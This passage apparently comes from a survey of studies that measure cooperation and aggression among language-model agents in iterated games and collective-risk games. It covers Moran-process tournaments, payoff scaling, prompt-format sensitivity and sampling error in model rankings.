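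The 28% threshold applies to large populations, but the study's populations had only 12 agents. Since agents do not play themselves, each cooperator meets one fewer cooperator than each aggressor does. With four cooperators out of 12, an aggressor still outscores a cooperator over its 11 matches, by 16.2 to 15.6. Cooperators score higher only when there are at least five of them, or 42% of the population.

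### From payoffs to tournament results

The study simulated selection with a Moran process. At each step, every agent plays every other agent. The process then copies one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. The process stops when all 12 agents are the same type. If payoffs made no difference, each type would take over with probability equal to its starting share.

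Selection of this kind is fairly weak. In the two-type Gemini game, a lone aggressor among 11 cooperators would take over in about 3.4% of runs, and a lone cooperator among 11 aggressors in about 6.1%, compared with 8.3% if there were no selection. Selection therefore works against a newcomer in both populations, but the newcomer can still take over by chance.

Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times for each condition. Balanced populations started with four agents of each type, and the others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. In half the conditions, each action had a 10% chance of flipping to the opposite one. The table shows how often the population ended up entirely aggressive. The second column comes from the two-type payoff tables without errors.

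| Model and prompt | Cooperation does better | Balanced, no errors | Balanced, errors | Aggressive majority, no errors | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose | Above 28% | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Prose | Above 23% | 19% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Refine | Above 2% | 21% | 36% | 56% | 73% |
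| GPT-5.4 Mini, Default | Always | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default | Always | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |

In balanced populations without errors, cooperation was the most common outcome for ten of the twelve pairs. For the other two, it was neutrality, which is also fairly cooperative, since neutral agents cooperated with each other 88% to 100% of the time under the Default prompt. Without errors, every pair ended aggressive less often than chance, even with an aggressive majority.

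Errors raised the number of aggressive outcomes for all twelve pairs, from both starting points. With errors, nine pairs still ended aggressive no more often than chance, so the increase does not mean that aggression became the better strategy. The three exceptions are in the first three rows of the table, and they are also the only pairs for which aggression was a strict equilibrium in the two-type table. For most of the others, errors seem to have weakened cooperation's advantage, so chance determined the outcome of more runs.

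Data from Willis and colleagues support this reading. When ChatGPT-4o used the Refine prompt, cooperation earned more than aggression against every type of partner, with or without errors. In a balanced population, though, a cooperative agent's total exceeded an aggressive agent's by 13% without errors but only 5% with them. Aggressive outcomes rose from 19% without errors to 28% with them. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors disguise aggression because a partner cannot tell an accident from deliberate exploitation, which may explain why the gap narrowed.

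The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the models wrote separate strategies for the games with errors, so the programs differ as well as the error rate.

Moran results also depend on the absolute level of the payoffs, which the equilibrium tests correctly ignore. Adding 10 points to every payoff would not change any best reply, but it would cut the 13% lead to less than 3% and make selection much weaker. An assessor who wants to know whether cooperation is an equilibrium should use the payoff table and treat the Moran percentages as a forecast for one particular way of replacing agents.

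### Four Chinese models and a different translator

In the May study, each developer's own model turned its strategies into code, so a model that wrote cooperative strategies but coded them badly could look aggressive. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) avoided this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate the strategies of four Chinese models into code.

In balanced populations under the Default prompt and without errors, the share of aggressive outcomes was 1% for Qwen3-Max, 2% for Kimi K2.5, 8% for GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average was 5%, the same as for the four models in the May study. But cooperation was the most common outcome for only six of the twelve model-prompt pairs. *Not a Monolith* compares this with nine of twelve for the earlier models. A later correction to the May study raised that nine to ten.

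The gap does not show that the Chinese models are less cooperative. When DeepSeek V4 retranslated about a tenth of the programs, the most common outcome changed for five of the twelve pairs, and the number of pairs where cooperation was most common rose from six to nine. Every change was between cooperative and neutral. Programs of these two types mostly cooperate with each other, so selection barely favors one over the other, just as it favors neither tit-for-tat nor always-cooperate when nobody defects. The aggressive shares under the Default prompt changed by at most 4 percentage points.

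A low rate of aggression without errors also did not reliably predict a low rate with them. Under the Default prompt, errors raised Qwen3-Max's share of aggressive outcomes from 1% to 44%, the highest for any balanced population in either study.

### Stakes and language

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten changes how language models play, even though it leaves the equilibria and the results of the refinement tests unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size. A classifier then matched each agent's moves to one of four standard strategies.

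As the stakes rose, the share of agents that always defected roughly halved. For GPT-4o it fell from about 49% to 21%, while for Mistral Large it hardly changed. An evolutionary model with the same payoffs instead predicted that the share would rise with the stakes until almost all agents always defected.

Stakes play different roles in the two results, so the results contradict each other less than they seem to. In the evolutionary model, an agent copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1Δ)), where Δ is the other agent's lead in payoff. A lead of 1 point gives a copying probability of 52.5%, and multiplying the stakes by ten raises it to 73%. Higher stakes therefore make selection stronger, and defection is the best choice in the last round of a match of known length. In the language model tests, higher stakes meant larger numbers in the prompt, and the models did not copy one another.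 Huynh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that alignment training and human-like patterns in the training data made the models more cautious about defecting.

Agents' strategies also varied with the language of the prompt. The classifier labelled about 60% of agents playing in Arabic or Chinese as unconditional cooperators or defectors, compared with 50% to 53% in English, French and Vietnamese. These differences are less certain than the effect of stakes, because ten rounds give limited evidence about a strategy and roughly a quarter of the confidently classified agents fitted more than one strategy. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, where 50 GPT-4o agents evolved prompts over 100 generations, cooperation survived in English, French and Hindi, although the Hindi populations drifted towards defection and the French ones were the most volatile.

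### Auditing the prompt

The October 2026 audit in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* changed how the prompt presented information without changing the game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when given a plain description of their strategic persona, but only 23.0% of the time when given a more descriptive version of the same persona. For each part of the prompt, the table shows the largest difference in cooperation rate between any two versions, in percentage points.

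| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Format of the memory | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

GPT-5.2's cooperation shifted by an average of 75 points against its own copy, compared with 27 points against four fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, so tests against simple opponents would have missed much of the effect. Each copy's change in behaviour presumably gave the other a reason to change as well. DeepSeek's cooperation shifted less against its own copy than against the fixed strategies.

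An estimated game should not represent GPT-5.2 with a single row, because the model's behavior can change with the prompt format. An assessor could enter each plausible format as a separate agent, or limit the conclusion to the exact prompt tested. The audit proposes a similar procedure, in which researchers state a claim, list the changes that should not affect it, test those changes, and narrow the claim if any of them affects it. Under that procedure, a claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate with each other would have to specify the format of the persona.

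### Missing agents and the size of the population

The game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* shows how the selected agent can change while the measured payoffs stay the same. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. When p is above one half, it is a strict equilibrium for each player to choose a total contribution of 20.

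Huynh and colleagues measured the payoffs of five models and simulated imitation among them. With six agents in the population, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute nothing in the last round. Within any one group, whoever contributes less earns more, even if the group fails as a result. At p = 0.9, groups in the selected population reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, at moderate and high risk, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed its exact share. The favoured model changed from Qwen to Gemini when the population reached seven or eight agents.

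These winners stayed the same when the researchers resampled the matches, but changed when they removed one of the candidates. Error bars describe uncertainty about the agents in the table, not about agents missing from it.

To look for missing agents, researchers can calculate the best possible play against those already present. Huynh and colleagues checked every sequence of ten contributions against partners that followed fixed rules. If the other five players always contribute 4, the best response is to contribute nothing. None of the five models did this consistently, so a table containing only these models would understate the profit from exploiting generous partners.

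The same game shows how fragile an exact equilibrium can be with real agents. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target every time, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. At p = 0.9, an agent that pays 2 units extra keeps 18 for certain if at most one payment is missing. An agent that pays its exact share keeps 20 if no payment is missing and 2 on average if one is. Paying extra is therefore worthwhile if the chance of one missing payment is above one in nine. When the group needed every agent's final payment, Qwen skipped its own 92% of the time.

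### Why the studies disagree

Published rankings of models' cooperativeness conflict. Zúñiga Bolívar found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four models and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most aggressive. In a separate tournament, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros also found OpenAI's models more cooperative than Google's. But Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, who used older models and a game about donating to strangers, ranked Claude first, Gemini second and GPT last.

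These studies differ in the model versions, the game and the information players have about one another, so their rankings need not agree. Grouping models by developer is also imprecise. In the May study, the two Google models differed from each other more than some models from different companies did.

Findings on newer models also conflict. Zúñiga Bolívar found that the cooperative tendency persisted in them, while a 2026 study by Richard Willis and colleagues found that newer models led to worse outcomes in populations of hundreds. The second study used larger populations and a different selection process. Both findings could be correct, since adding one or two agents was enough to change which model the selection process favoured in the catastrophe game. Running both selection processes on the same payoff table would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

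### Sampling error and new versions

The percentages in the May study are less precise than they look with 500 runs per condition. The runs reduce the sampling error of each percentage to about 2 points, but they all use the same set of 75 programs. A different set might have produced different payoffs, and the study did not generate a second one. Its correction gives some idea of this risk, because the first version had mistakenly used only 21 and 7 programs for two of the Gemini 3.1 Pro conditions, and completing the sets changed the most common outcome in one of them.

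Errors in the estimated payoffs are most dangerous near a threshold. Suppose each payoff in the Gemini 2.5 Flash table had a standard error of 0.1. The 95% interval for aggression's 0.305 advantage against aggressors would then run from about 0.03 to 0.58. Even if cooperation's advantage against cooperators were known exactly, the share of cooperators needed to make cooperation the better choice could range from 3% to 43%.

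With the Refine prompt, the advantage is only 0.016. If payoffs vary between matches with a standard deviation of 0.5, an assessor would need about 7,500 matches in each of the two cells to distinguish this gap from zero. A gap of 0.305 would need about 21. The matches would have to use newly written programs, because replaying the same 25 programs does not reduce the uncertainty about what the model would write next time.

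Some tiny gaps are real, though. Under the Default prompt, Qwen3-Max's aggressive programs earned 1.000 against each other, while its cooperative programs earned 0.999 against them. The same gap arises when a tit-for-tat player meets a constant defector for 1,000 rounds and loses one point in the first. Aggression is therefore a strict equilibrium, but two cooperators among 12 agents are enough to reverse its advantage. Reporting the margin along with the test result distinguishes this case from the Gemini one.

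A new model version can change the equilibria even when the main results stay nearly the same. Under the Default prompt without errors, populations that started balanced ended aggressive 4% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Zúñiga Bolívar describes as virtually identical. But aggression was a strict equilibrium for the older model, because it earned 1.56 against itself while cooperation earned 1.41 against it. For the newer model, aggression was strictly dominated. This difference affected outcomes when aggressive agents started in the majority. Those populations ended aggressive 36% of the time with the older model and 12% with the newer one. Part of this change could come from how the strategies were translated into code, since ChatGPT-4o translated the older model's strategies.

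When one of ten agents changes, an assessor needs to replay only the ten pairings, out of 55, that involve it. Noticing the change is harder. Zúñiga Bolívar accessed the Chinese models through an outside service that controlled their hardware and numerical precision, so their behaviour could shift while their names stayed the same. Replaying a few recorded pairings at regular intervals would help detect such shifts.
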